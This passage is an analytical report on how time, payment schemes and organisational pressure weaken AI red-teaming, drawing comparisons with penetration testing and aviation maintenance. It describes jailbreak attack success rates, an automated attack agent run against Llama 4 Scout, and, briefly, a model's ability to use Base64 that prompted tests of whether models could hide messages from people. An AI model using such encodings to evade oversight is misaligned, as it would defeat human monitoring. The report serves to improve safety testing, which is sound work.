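The same interviews describe several pressures that are easy to mistake for lack of time. Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a delayed launch. One participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. The first results fell short of the standard for Apple's app store, and the staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. This is close to ordinary deadline pressure, but an extra week at the end would only partly relieve it, because the design would still be finished before red-teaming began.

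Some red teams also lacked the standing to insist on an unwelcome result, and a longer schedule would not have given it to them. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports as possible promotional material, but they angrily ordered the attacks to stop once it became clear how serious the flaw was. The red teams were also often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

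Compliance also limited what testers looked for. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the system would produce them. At a social media company, four testers each monitored their own set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the lists. Even with months to work, such a team could still find only the harms that somebody had already written down. An engineer at a shopping platform said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since that was enough to avoid regulators' attention without making the product worse for customers.

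One researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the bugs that the training method suggests, and become less creative. Closer contact with the developers can save setup time, but it may also make a red team more predictable.

Ren and colleagues conclude that time and profit don't fully explain resistance to red-teaming, which also arises because the findings challenge product plans and the people who set them. Their sample is small, and they found participants partly through personal referrals. More than half of the participants had less than a year of experience, and both stories of managers favouring the defenders come from contractors. The keyword lists may also reflect Chinese content rules more than industry practice elsewhere. The study shows that these pressures exist, but it can't establish how common they are or how many flaws each one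 causes testers to miss.

### How wording changes the results

In their study of red-team instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some methods stopped instead after a fixed number of queries, or when the search had settled on a result. Time was one of thirteen features that varied, along with the testers' expertise, the form of reporting and the incentives.

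Their simulated attacks measured the effect of wording. The success rates below pool all five openly available models under attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harmful behaviour | With examples 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With definitions 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| How precisely the instructions name the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |

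Examples may help because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. A precise target can lower the success rate when the model has strong defences against it. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best.

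The results for precision are the firmest, because the researchers varied it deliberately. They did not vary length, examples and definitions independently. All the instructions came from five original texts, only some of which had examples, so some of the apparent benefit of examples may come from other differences between the texts. A single AI judge scored all the attacks. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

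Rewriting instructions takes almost no compute, so it is one of the few improvements a team can still make when time is short. A rushed team may instead reuse the instructions from its last exercise, though the study did not cover this. Resource limits were also fixed throughout the simulations, so the study provides no estimate of how many more flaws a red team would find in two weeks than in thirty minutes.

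## How fixed prices and volume targets steer testing

How a client pays for testing affects which work testers skip. A tester paid per prompt loses income by spending a day on one odd response, while a tester paid by the day does not.

### What each payment scheme rewards

Suppose a contractor agrees to red-team a model for a fixed fee of $40,000, and each day of work costs the contractor $2,000. The contractor keeps $20,000 if the team works for ten days and $28,000 if it stops after six. If the team finds no flaw in either case, the buyer receives the same clean report.

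Losing the four days shortens only the search, from six days to two. At 167 attempts a day, the chance of finding a flaw that 0.5% of attempts trigger falls from 99% to 81%, and the chance of finding one that 0.05% trigger falls from 39% to 15%.

A contractor might work the full ten days to protect its reputation. If the rarer flaw is present, the extra four days cost $8,000 and cut the chance of missing it by 24 percentage points. The contractor recovers that money only if a missed flaw would cost it more than about $33,000 on average. If clients trace only one missed flaw in ten back to the contractor, each traced flaw would have to cost it over $330,000, more than eight times the fee. The team may keep working out of professional pride, but it has little financial reason to do so under the contract.

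Under a day rate of $4,000, the buyer would pay $40,000 for ten days and $24,000 for six. Each extra day would add $2,000 to the contractor's profit, whereas under the fixed price it would take $2,000 away. The contractor could pursue doubtful leads without losing money, but it would also gain by working slowly, so the buyer would have reason to cap the number of days.

| Scheme | How the tester earns more | Work it favours | Main weakness |
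|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Finishing in fewer days | Fast setup, reuse of old tests | Every day of follow-up reduces profit |
| Day rate | Working more days | Follow-up and hard problems | Slow work pays as well as careful work |
| Pay per prompt or task | Handling more items | Bulk attempts, quick judgements | Three days on one lead may earn almost nothing |
| Pay per finding (bounty) | Getting more flaws accepted, or more serious ones | Flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove | Failed searches earn nothing |
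| Grant | Winning the next grant | Long projects and new methods | The funder's interests may decide what gets tested |

A grant usually pays for a period of work, so a grant-funded evaluator gains nothing by stopping early on one model. But it still has limited staff and needs access to developers' models. Lawrence Chan's remark to Axios about staying on developers' good side applies even to an evaluator that takes no money from them.

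The table sets out what each payment rule makes profitable, but there is too little public evidence from AI red-teaming to test those claims. Feffer and colleagues found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety, but they did not test the effect of payment in their simulations. Ahmad and colleagues call OpenAI's external red-teaming expensive without giving prices. No public source appears to show what developers typically pay contractors, how many contracts have a fixed price, or whether one way of paying uncovers more flaws than another.

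### Why rewarding what is counted draws effort from the rest

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker whose job has several parts, some easier to measure than others. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each part, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each unit of measured output.

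Take a tester with two tasks, sending prompts (effort t₁) and following up leads (effort t₂). The employer can count prompts exactly but cannot measure follow-up at all, so pay is

αt₁ + β

Suppose the tester's tiredness and lost time depend only on the total hours worked, t₁ + t₂. An hour of prompting earns α and an equally tiring hour of follow-up earns nothing, so any α above zero gives the tester a reason to spend every hour on prompts. If α is zero, neither task pays more than the other, and the tester can divide the time as the employer asks.

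Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when part of the output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for the same person's attention. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing skills. The result depends on workers making some effort without extra pay, so a fixed wage would not help with a tester who does no work without an incentive.

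A salaried tester on a fixed wage gains nothing by stopping after six days, while the contractor in the example, on a fixed price, gains $8,000. The fixed price strongly rewards cutting costs at the expense of thoroughness. The contractor can measure the savings to the dollar, but the buyer can hardly measure thoroughness at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Laffont and Tirole, who found that concern for quality helps explain cost-plus contracts, in which the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee.

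The model also supports separating jobs by how easy they are to measure. A developer could pay one team by volume to rerun known attacks and pay another a salary to look for new ones. This would work less well in red-teaming than on a production line, because good leads often come from bulk testing, and a team paid by volume has little reason to watch for odd responses and pass them on.

### What happened in penetration testing

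Penetration testing, in which a company hires outsiders to attack its own computer systems, is an older market with similar problems. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, a 2016 study conducted jointly with the British Standards Institution (BSI), Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people, nearly all in Britain. Of these, 32 worked for testing firms, 15 were clients, and seven came from bodies that set standards or coordinate the industry.

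Testing firms complained that clients bought mainly on price and gave them few chances to discuss the clients' needs. Clients often could not tell the firms apart, even some with official approval, and one client said it almost felt as if "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert".

Short engagements also limited how deeply firms tested. Testers can list a weakness they find or exploit it, which means using it to break in. Some firms said they no longer had time to test their exploits rigorously before using them on a client's systems. Knowles and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to a shift towards tests that only argue that an attack would work. Other causes were that many clients disliked exploitation, testers worried about damaging live services, and some saw the restraint as a sign of a maturing profession. One firm said that even its experienced testers could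 not meet a published standard for web applications in the time clients were willing to pay for.

How firms earned money also affected their reports. Only nine of the 32 people from testing firms said they included proofs of concept, such as a command the client could run to check whether a flaw was still there. Most firms offered retests instead, usually for an extra fee. One interviewee called leaving out the proofs a "business decision", and another noted that testers usually produce this material anyway, for their own retests.

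Reports varied widely in quality, and one client said they were often little more than the output of an automatic scanner. Small clients were the most satisfied, while larger ones, which typically had more technical staff, saw more variation. Small clients may have been less able to recognise a poor report.

Clients sometimes weakened the tests. British public bodies had to pass a government-approved test to use a shared network, and several interviewees said that other bodies deliberately narrowed the scope so that testers would find less. Two testing firms had heard the same. Paying testers more would not solve this, because these clients want a short list of flaws.

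Knowles and colleagues conclude that the industry needs common standards for the start and end of an engagement, but not for the attack itself. They recommend shared definitions of each type of service and guidelines for reports. Shared terms would help clients understand what they are buying and let firms compete on quality, according to an earlier BSI survey from the same project, Knowles, Baron and McGarr's *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*. Most interviewees opposed a standard testing method, and firms wanted the freedom to adapt their work to each client.

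Agreed definitions would help a buyer who paid for a penetration test and received an automatic scan. They would help less with the contractor who stops after six days, since a team can meet a minimum standard and still abandon most of its leads. The interviews also show only what people in the industry believed, and nobody measured how many flaws the short engagements missed. Testing firms were happy with their own reports but harshly critical of their competitors'.

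### Time limits for people who rate AI answers

AI companies also pay large numbers of people to judge individual answers, often under a time limit. Most of these raters are not red-teamers, but like people who review attack transcripts, they have to decide whether an answer is wrong or harmful.

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes online gig work that included reviewing AI output and writing some prompts. The software timed each task, used the times to calculate performance, and gave the task to someone else if the worker exceeded the time limit. Salomons calls strict time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". Salomons had previously worked in government, where teams would delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug.

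Google's raters have described similar pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg finding that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts the pay of later raters in the United States at $16 to $21 an hour. A time limit on each task makes hourly pay similar to pay per item, and at three minutes an answer, these raters would earn between 80 cents and $1.05 per judgement.

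A rule about skipping tasks can have the same effect. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that raters employed through the contractor GlobalLogic could at first skip prompts outside their expertise. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the knowledge they lacked. Unlike a skipped task, a partial rating looks like finished work unless someone reads the note.

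Responding to the criticism, a Google spokesperson said that the ratings "help us measure how well our systems are working" but do not directly affect the company's models, according to Futurism. If so, errors made in haste would distort Google's measurements of how well its models perform.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of American data workers. The two probably reinforce each other, because a worker who can see the timer but doesn't know how the company judges accuracy has a reason to focus on finishing in time.

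These accounts come from workers and journalists, and none compares the error rates of hurried and unhurried raters. Controlled evidence on how to pay people who check things comes from other fields, including an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Bounties and competitions

Bounties reward success, so the buyer doesn't pay for idle days or failed prompts. They can also attract people who may try kinds of attack that a small team would not think of. But searchers earn nothing for a search that fails. If a flaw takes ten hours to find on average and earns $1,000, the work pays $100 an hour. A flaw that takes 300 hours has to earn $30,000 to match that rate, and the searcher must be able to go many weeks without income. For this reason, Anthropic switched its private competition on Fable's safeguards to hourly pay.

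Bounties also tend to produce duplicates. Suppose 100 people each have a 30% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding a hard one. On average, 30 of them will report the easy flaw, while the chance that anyone finds the hard one is only about 10%. Someone still has to read all 30 reports, though 29 are duplicates. Higher rewards for serious or unusual flaws can offset this, but only if the organiser can tell in advance what a hard search is worth.

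Competitions can also reward speed directly. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, set three or four 25-minute sessions, each with a different model. Participants choose their own tasks and try to complete as many as possible. Two of three judges must approve each submission, so careless entries don't count. But participants are ranked by their number of successes, so someone who spends a whole session on one difficult task can score at most one point in that session. Ties go to the person with the higher success rate, which further discourages attempting tasks that might fail.

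This format may work well for introducing many people to red-teaming, but the number of successes it produces is weak evidence of how hard a model is to break. No public study appears to have measured what share of submissions to AI bounties or competitions are duplicate or shallow.

### Whether automation removes the trade-off

Automated attacks are meant to provide both volume and thoroughness. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) make one of the strongest claims for automation, that their system cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, whose platform runs the system.

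The user describes in ordinary language what to test. An AI agent then chooses the attacks, writes and runs the code, scores the answers and prepares a report. In the case study, the agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025. It carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials in total, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

The case study used only a small part of what the system offers.

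| Feature | Available in the system | Used in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strategies | More than 45 | 3 |
| Ways of rewording or encoding a request | More than 450 | 4, plus the unaltered request |
| Categories of harm or failure | 15 | 2 |

The case study tested 68 goals in two categories, harmful content and bias. It did not cover attacks on AI agents that use tools, or attacks through images or sound, although the system supports both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the test took three hours because its scope was limited. They say, based on their company's unpublished work, that a comprehensive assessment takes days instead of weeks. They also concede that no fixed catalogue of attacks can claim complete coverage, and that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They did not time a human team on the same 68 goals, so the case study does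 not measure how much time the system saved.

The headline success rate is also generous. The paper reports that 85% of attacks succeeded, which matches its 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But it classifies only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks, and the other 253 as refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks it classified as refusals. One AI model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

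Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can make mistakes or exaggerate severity, and their system lets people correct the scores. If one person had spent the entire three hours checking the 573 findings, they would have had about 19 seconds for each.

Faster automation mainly increases the number of attempts, which helps only if the tester uses a kind of attack that can work. Suppose there are 45 kinds of attack, a model is vulnerable to only one of them, and each attempt of that kind succeeds 1% of the time. A tester who picks three kinds at random and makes 1,000 attempts with each has about a 7% chance of finding the flaw. Making ten times as many attempts with the same three kinds leaves the chance at 7%. Spreading the original 3,000 attempts evenly across all 45 kinds raises it to 49%.

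Even 45 kinds cover only the methods that somebody has catalogued. Ahmad and colleagues describe flaws that human testers found before OpenAI had an automatic test for them, and automation then made it cheap to test for them repeatedly. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o, which can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Others noticed that GPT-4 could read and write text in a simple encoding called Base64, which led OpenAI to test whether models could hide messages from people. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those the human testers had written.

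Automation has an advantage on well-defined tasks. Dheekonda and two colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attacks on 30 AI security challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Two of these three researchers also worked on that analysis. Each challenge gave the attacker a set goal, so the result shows that programs are good at reaching a known target, but the challenges didn't test how well they decide what to look for.

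Systems like Dreadnode's can also make it easier to try more kinds of attack, because a user can ask for a different strategy in one sentence instead of writing new code. If such a system cut setup from three days to a few hours, a ten-day engagement would have nearly nine days of search instead of six, and a five-day engagement nearly four instead of one. Whether testers spend the saved time searching depends on the contract. A contractor with a fixed fee of $40,000 could spend the three saved days on unfamiliar kinds of attack, or finish early and keep another $6,000.

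## How production pressure wears down checking in maintenance and other hazardous work

A contractor who finishes early to save $6,000 makes a single decision, but investigators have traced accidents in aviation, shipping and space flight to many such decisions, made over years and across departments. Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanations of how this happens. In all four accounts, people mostly cut back on checking for ordinary reasons, without deciding to take a bigger risk.

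### Rasmussen on drift towards the limit of safe work

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within three limits: bankruptcy, a workload the staff cannot cope with, and unsafe work. Managers demand lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both responses bring the work closer to the limit of safety. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they last.

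The drift happens through small experiments. Conditions change from day to day, so people keep varying how they work. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of molecules in a gas. People tend to keep the variations that save effort or money. No written procedure can foresee every local condition, so in practice nobody follows the rules to the letter. Obeying every rule would disrupt work enough that civil servants can use it as a form of strike.

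Hazardous industries use several layers of defence, so that if one check misses a fault, another may catch it. These layers also hide the drift, because a person who skips one check sees no immediate effect. How much that person can safely skip depends on what others have already skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none of them could see how their choices combined.

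Rasmussen argues that removing the immediate cause of such an accident would only have postponed it, because another ordinary slip would have set it off later. He recommends finding the limits of safe work and making them visible to the people who approach them. He thinks working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a wide margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably.

### Hollnagel's shortcuts and Woods's sacrifice decisions

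Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off applies to single tasks as well as whole organisations. *The ETTO Principle* describes it as a trade-off between the time and effort people spend preparing for an activity and what they spend doing it. Hounsgaard (2018), in slides on the principle, notes that people who prepare for too long may have too little time to act, while those who prepare too little may act wrongly. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity fails without some minimum of each.

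Hollnagel describes typical shortcuts by what people tell themselves when they take them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, written for hospitals, quotes several examples, including "It looks fine" and "It normally works". An AI tester with forty leads to check and three days left could say either about a filter that lets through one phrasing in thirty. These judgements are usually right, so people keep making them.

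Hollnagel argues that if everyone tried to be thorough, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve. He suggests insisting on thoroughness where work passes between parts of a system and the handover is critical to both output and safety. In AI evaluation, the step from the checkpoint that outsiders tested to the version the developer releases looks like such a handover.

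Woods, who helped found resilience engineering with Hollnagel, looks at how whole organisations handle the conflict. In *How to design a safety organization*, he observes that when pressure for output rises, people struggling to cope give up tasks that serve long-term goals such as safety. A sacrifice decision instead gives up output to protect those goals. Woods calls it a paradox that "safety investments are most important when least affordable". An extra day of checking is most valuable when everyone is rushing, which is also when a day's delay is most disruptive.

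The people who ask for such sacrifices tend to lose influence. Woods describes their problem as "cold water and an empty gun". They raise doubts that stop work (the cold water), but have little to offer when managers ask for help that fits the budget (the empty gun). Managers listen to them after an accident, then gradually stop as the memory fades. Woods would give a safety group its own money and leaders outside the normal chain of command.

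### Vaughan on deviations that come to seem normal

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Vaughan, a sociologist, found that NASA had been launching shuttles with known flaws in the boosters for years, and that the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had been responsible for the earlier risk assessments. She had expected to confirm the usual explanation, that managers ignored engineers' warnings and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that much of it was wrong.

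She called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. When the next shuttle returned safely, they came to expect that much damage. Slightly worse damage then looked like a small change from the last flight, though it was a large change from the original design. The standard can shift this way without anyone breaking a rule. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure therefore plays a less direct part than in the usual one.

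### Time pressure in aircraft maintenance

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2001) analysed 1,359 responses to a survey of licensed aircraft maintenance engineers. Its predecessor had sent out about 4,600 questionnaires in late 1998. In 610 responses, the engineer described an event that could have endangered an aircraft or a worker. Pressure was the most common contributing factor, present in 23.5% of these events, followed by equipment problems at 14.4%.

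Hobbs and Williamson (2003), in *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, found that across 619 events, rule violations were associated with time pressure and memory lapses with fatigue. The ATSB also found that procedure shortcuts were most closely tied to pressure, although it linked memory lapses to pressure more than to fatigue. In one case, an engineer forgot to fill an engine's oil tank and then, short of time, skipped the test run that might have revealed the mistake. The engine needed extensive repairs.

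Skipping checks was common even when nothing went wrong. Hobbs (2004), in *Latent Failures in the Hangar*, reports that over 30% of the Australian engineers had deliberately skipped a functional check or an engine run at least once in the previous year. Over 30% had signed off a task before it was complete. Engineers took such shortcuts more often in line maintenance, the day-to-day work that keeps aircraft flying, than in base maintenance, and Hobbs suggests tighter deadlines as a possible reason. One engineer told the ATSB that management wanted staff to follow procedures to the letter and also "not to be obstructive".

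The survey does not show how much time pressure increases the risk of error. If engineers were also under pressure in 23.5% of the jobs that went well, the figure would not suggest that pressure made any difference. The link between pressure and shortcuts is more informative, because it comes from comparing different kinds of error. But engineers may also find it easier to blame time pressure for a shortcut than for fumbling a tool. Only 29% of engineers replied, and they chose which event to describe.

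### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In the tail of an MD-83, a motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut. This tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that helps control whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads had worn away, and the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch.

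The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airline had not greased the jackscrew enough. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) traced how the airline had lengthened the intervals between greasings and between end-play checks, which measure how worn the nut is by how loosely the screw sits in it.

| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | End-play check interval |
|---|---|---|
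| 1985–1987 | 500 (in 1987) | 5,000 flight hours (in 1985) |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months, about 6,400 flight hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (8 months) | 30 months, about 9,550 flight hours |
| After the crash, by order of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 650 | 2,000 flight hours |

After the 1996 changes, the airline was still greasing well within the manufacturer's recommended interval, which by then was 3,600 hours. But the original designers had specified 300 to 350 hours, and nobody had consulted Boeing's design engineers about the longer interval.

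The end-play check was part of a larger maintenance package. The airline extended the interval for the whole package, using records from five aircraft, without considering the end-play check separately. It also set the interval in months, with no limit on flight hours, while its aircraft were flying more each month. As a result, a 15% longer interval in months meant about 50% more flight hours between checks.

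The longer interval was harmless as long as the nut wore normally. According to the NTSB's full report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the expected rate was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, so the play would grow by about 0.01 inch in the 9,550 hours between checks. The permitted maximum is 0.040 inch. But in the 1960s the manufacturer had seen nuts wear up to seven times as fast. At that rate, the play would grow by about 0.07 inch between checks and pass the limit long before the next one.

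Mechanics last checked this aircraft's jackscrew in September 1997. They measured 0.040 inch, exactly at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, another measurement gave 0.033 inch, and the aircraft went back into service. The next check was due in March 2000, more than a month after the crash. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's maximum interval of 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours, it would have checked the part at least 1,800 flight hours before the accident. That check might have caught the wear, though the NTSB found the measurement unreliable.

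The airline and the FAA had apparently taken the jackscrew's lack of significant maintenance history as sufficient reason to check it less often. The NTSB objected that this was not an adequate justification for a critical part. In The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), published three weeks after the crash, the airline attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability".

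There is less evidence that cost or schedule pressure drove these changes. The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither, and investigators could not establish how the airline had justified extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. A financial motive is plausible, since longer intervals mean less maintenance work. Schedule pressure is clearer on the day of the crash, when dispatchers appear to have tried to persuade the crew to continue to San Francisco instead of diverting to Los Angeles. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that the airline had no full-time director of maintenance or of safety, which the NTSB saw as a lack of emphasis on both.

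### The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

Investigators linked schedule pressure to the Columbia accident much more directly. A briefcase-sized piece of foam damaged the shuttle's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, an International Space Station module, by a set date. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA had set that date with Congress in 2001, choosing 19 February 2004, to calm concerns about a project that was late and over budget.

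*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was any pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot. Interviews with managers alone would have revealed no problem.

Some checks had also weakened. In a 2004 SpaceRef article, a member of the board criticised how Kennedy Space Center and its main contractor ran the programme meant to protect spacecraft from stray objects and debris. Kennedy and the contractor had written their own definitions, which did not match those of other NASA centres. The article also describes a preoccupation with the launch date that led to an enormous amount of overtime.

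The board compared decisions about foam with the earlier decisions about O-rings and found that they had followed the same course. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, it concluded that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected results had all returned to NASA since Challenger. This fits Woods's claim that the lessons of an accident fade, but it is not an independent test, because Woods had given the board his own analysis during the investigation.

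### How a thinner check becomes the normal one

Both organisations went on operating for years after they began accepting less checking or more damage. Such a period is poor evidence of safety, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fleet develops 100 faults a year, and two independent checks each catch 90% of the faults that reach them. On average, one fault a year gets past both. If each check weakens until it catches only half, 25 get through.

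If one in a hundred of the missed faults causes an accident, the fleet goes from one accident a century to one every four years. It still has a 78% chance of getting through a given year without an accident, down from 99%. A manager who reviews the change after such a year sees lower costs and no harm, and has little reason to restore the old checks.

Feedback can take even longer. In 1985, a Japanese Boeing 747 crashed and killed 520 people because of a faulty repair that had held for seven years. Hobbs cites a manager who complained that mechanics have often forgotten what happened by the time anyone discovers a fault. Smaller problems can also go unreported. Over 60% of the Australian engineers had corrected a colleague's error without recording it, and Hobbs warns that outside maintenance firms may keep quiet about minor incidents for fear of losing their contracts. AI evaluators who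 depend on developers for access have a similar reason to avoid conflict with them.

The next cut in checking then starts from the reduced level. When Alaska Airlines moved its end-play check from every 26 months to every 30 in 1996, the new interval was only four months longer than the previous one, but nearly twice as long as the 1985 interval of 5,000 flight hours.

### What could happen over successive model releases

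The same process could affect the testing of successive AI models, though this is an inference from other industries. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on a developer's first model, and the developer cuts the number by a fifth for each later release. The chances below are for two flaws from the earlier examples, an uncommon one that 0.5% of attempts trigger and a rare one that 0.05% trigger.

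| Release | Attempts | Chance of finding the uncommon flaw | Chance of finding the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 2 | 800 | 98% | 33% |
| 3 | 640 | 96% | 27% |
| 4 | 512 | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 410 | 87% | 19% |
| 6 | 328 | 81% | 15% |

No single cut lowers either chance by more than about seven percentage points. A manager who compares each plan only with the previous one approves a 20% saving five times and never has to consider the combined cut of about two thirds. If nobody outside finds the flaws, each release also seems to confirm that the last cut was safe.

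A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft part. Each model release is a new system that may have new abilities, whereas an airline that extends an inspection interval still has the same part. But attackers start work as soon as a model is public, so a developer will probably learn of a common jailbreak much sooner than an airline learns of a worn nut. Drift is therefore more likely in the search for rare flaws, and for dangerous abilities that few outsiders have the skill to test.

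Rasmussen's point about layers of defence may also apply to AI evaluation, since several organisations often test the same model. An outside evaluator with only three days may count on the developer's red team to cover the rest, while the developer cites the evaluator's finding of no problems. Each can then test less without noticing that the other is also testing less.

The disclosed testing windows only partly support the idea of drift. AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank over several releases, but its exclusion in September 2026 was a single decision, and METR's last window was longer than its first.

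### Objections to these theories

In hindsight, ordinary trade-offs look reckless. Woods and Cook (1999) argue in *Characteristics of Patient Safety* that all real work involves trading risk against other goals, but that after an accident people talk as if safety were absolute. Rasmussen argues that investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule, because people routinely break formal rules as part of established practice.

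It is fairer to judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it. By that standard, Alaska Airlines had a reasonable defence for its greasing interval, which was shorter than the manufacturer recommended, but a weaker one for its end-play check interval. Anyone could have noticed in 1996 that the end-play interval matched the manufacturer's limit in months but exceeded its limit in flight hours by about a third, and that the airline had no technical data on the jackscrew to justify the difference.

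The theories are also hard to disprove, because one can say that an organisation drifted if it has an accident, and that it has not yet drifted far enough if it has none. Hollnagel's statement that people make his trade-off "frequently – or always" also rules out very little.

Narrower versions of the drift theory can be tested. If drift is real, checks should shrink faster when skipping them has no visible effect than when it causes immediate problems. They should also shrink in quiet periods, when costs are under pressure. The jackscrew intervals fit the second prediction, but they are one case, chosen because the aircraft crashed. An airline's maintenance records or an AI developer's logs of testing hours could provide evidence against the theory, for instance by showing steady effort through many quiet years.

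That choice of cases is a problem for the whole field. Investigators write long reports about crashes but none about airlines that lengthened their maintenance intervals without crashing. At least one other operator of this family of aircraft had a longer interval between end-play checks than Alaska Airlines. Nobody can say how often drift ends in disaster without knowing how many organisations have reduced their checks and had no accident.

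The Australian survey avoids part of this problem because its questions covered ordinary work as well as mistakes. Nearly a third of the engineers had skipped a functional check within a year, yet very few of the events they described led to accidents, and in most cases someone corrected the problem before the aircraft flew. The survey therefore supports the claim that people often skip checks without visible harm, but not that disaster usually follows. Some of the skipped checks were probably unnecessary, and an organisation that never dropped a check would waste a lot of work.

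## What studies of inspection and auditing show about speed, workload and payment

Studies of routine inspection compare faster and slower work across thousands of ordinary cases, which avoids the main weakness of accident reports. Most are observational, however, and faster workers may also differ in skill or get easier cases. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India, but it tested how auditors are chosen, paid and checked, not how fast they work.

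### Speed and the share of faults found

Colin Drury, an engineer who studied industrial inspection, divided the inspector's job into a search for possible faults and a decision about each one. In a simple model of the search, the inspector's eye moves over the item at random. The chance of finding a given fault within t seconds is then

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time needed to find it. This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts with time in place of the number of attempts. If τ is 10 seconds, the inspector finds the fault 39% of the time in 5 seconds, 63% in 10 and 86% in 20.

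Each extra second of inspection adds less to the chance of finding a fault than the one before, so hurrying can make sense on a production line. An inspector with an hour and an endless supply of items, each with one such fault, would catch about 283 faults at 5 seconds an item but only 156 at 20 seconds. The faster inspector would also pass 61% of the faulty items, compared with 14% for the slower one. A red team usually has only one model to examine, so it has no other item to spend the saved time on.

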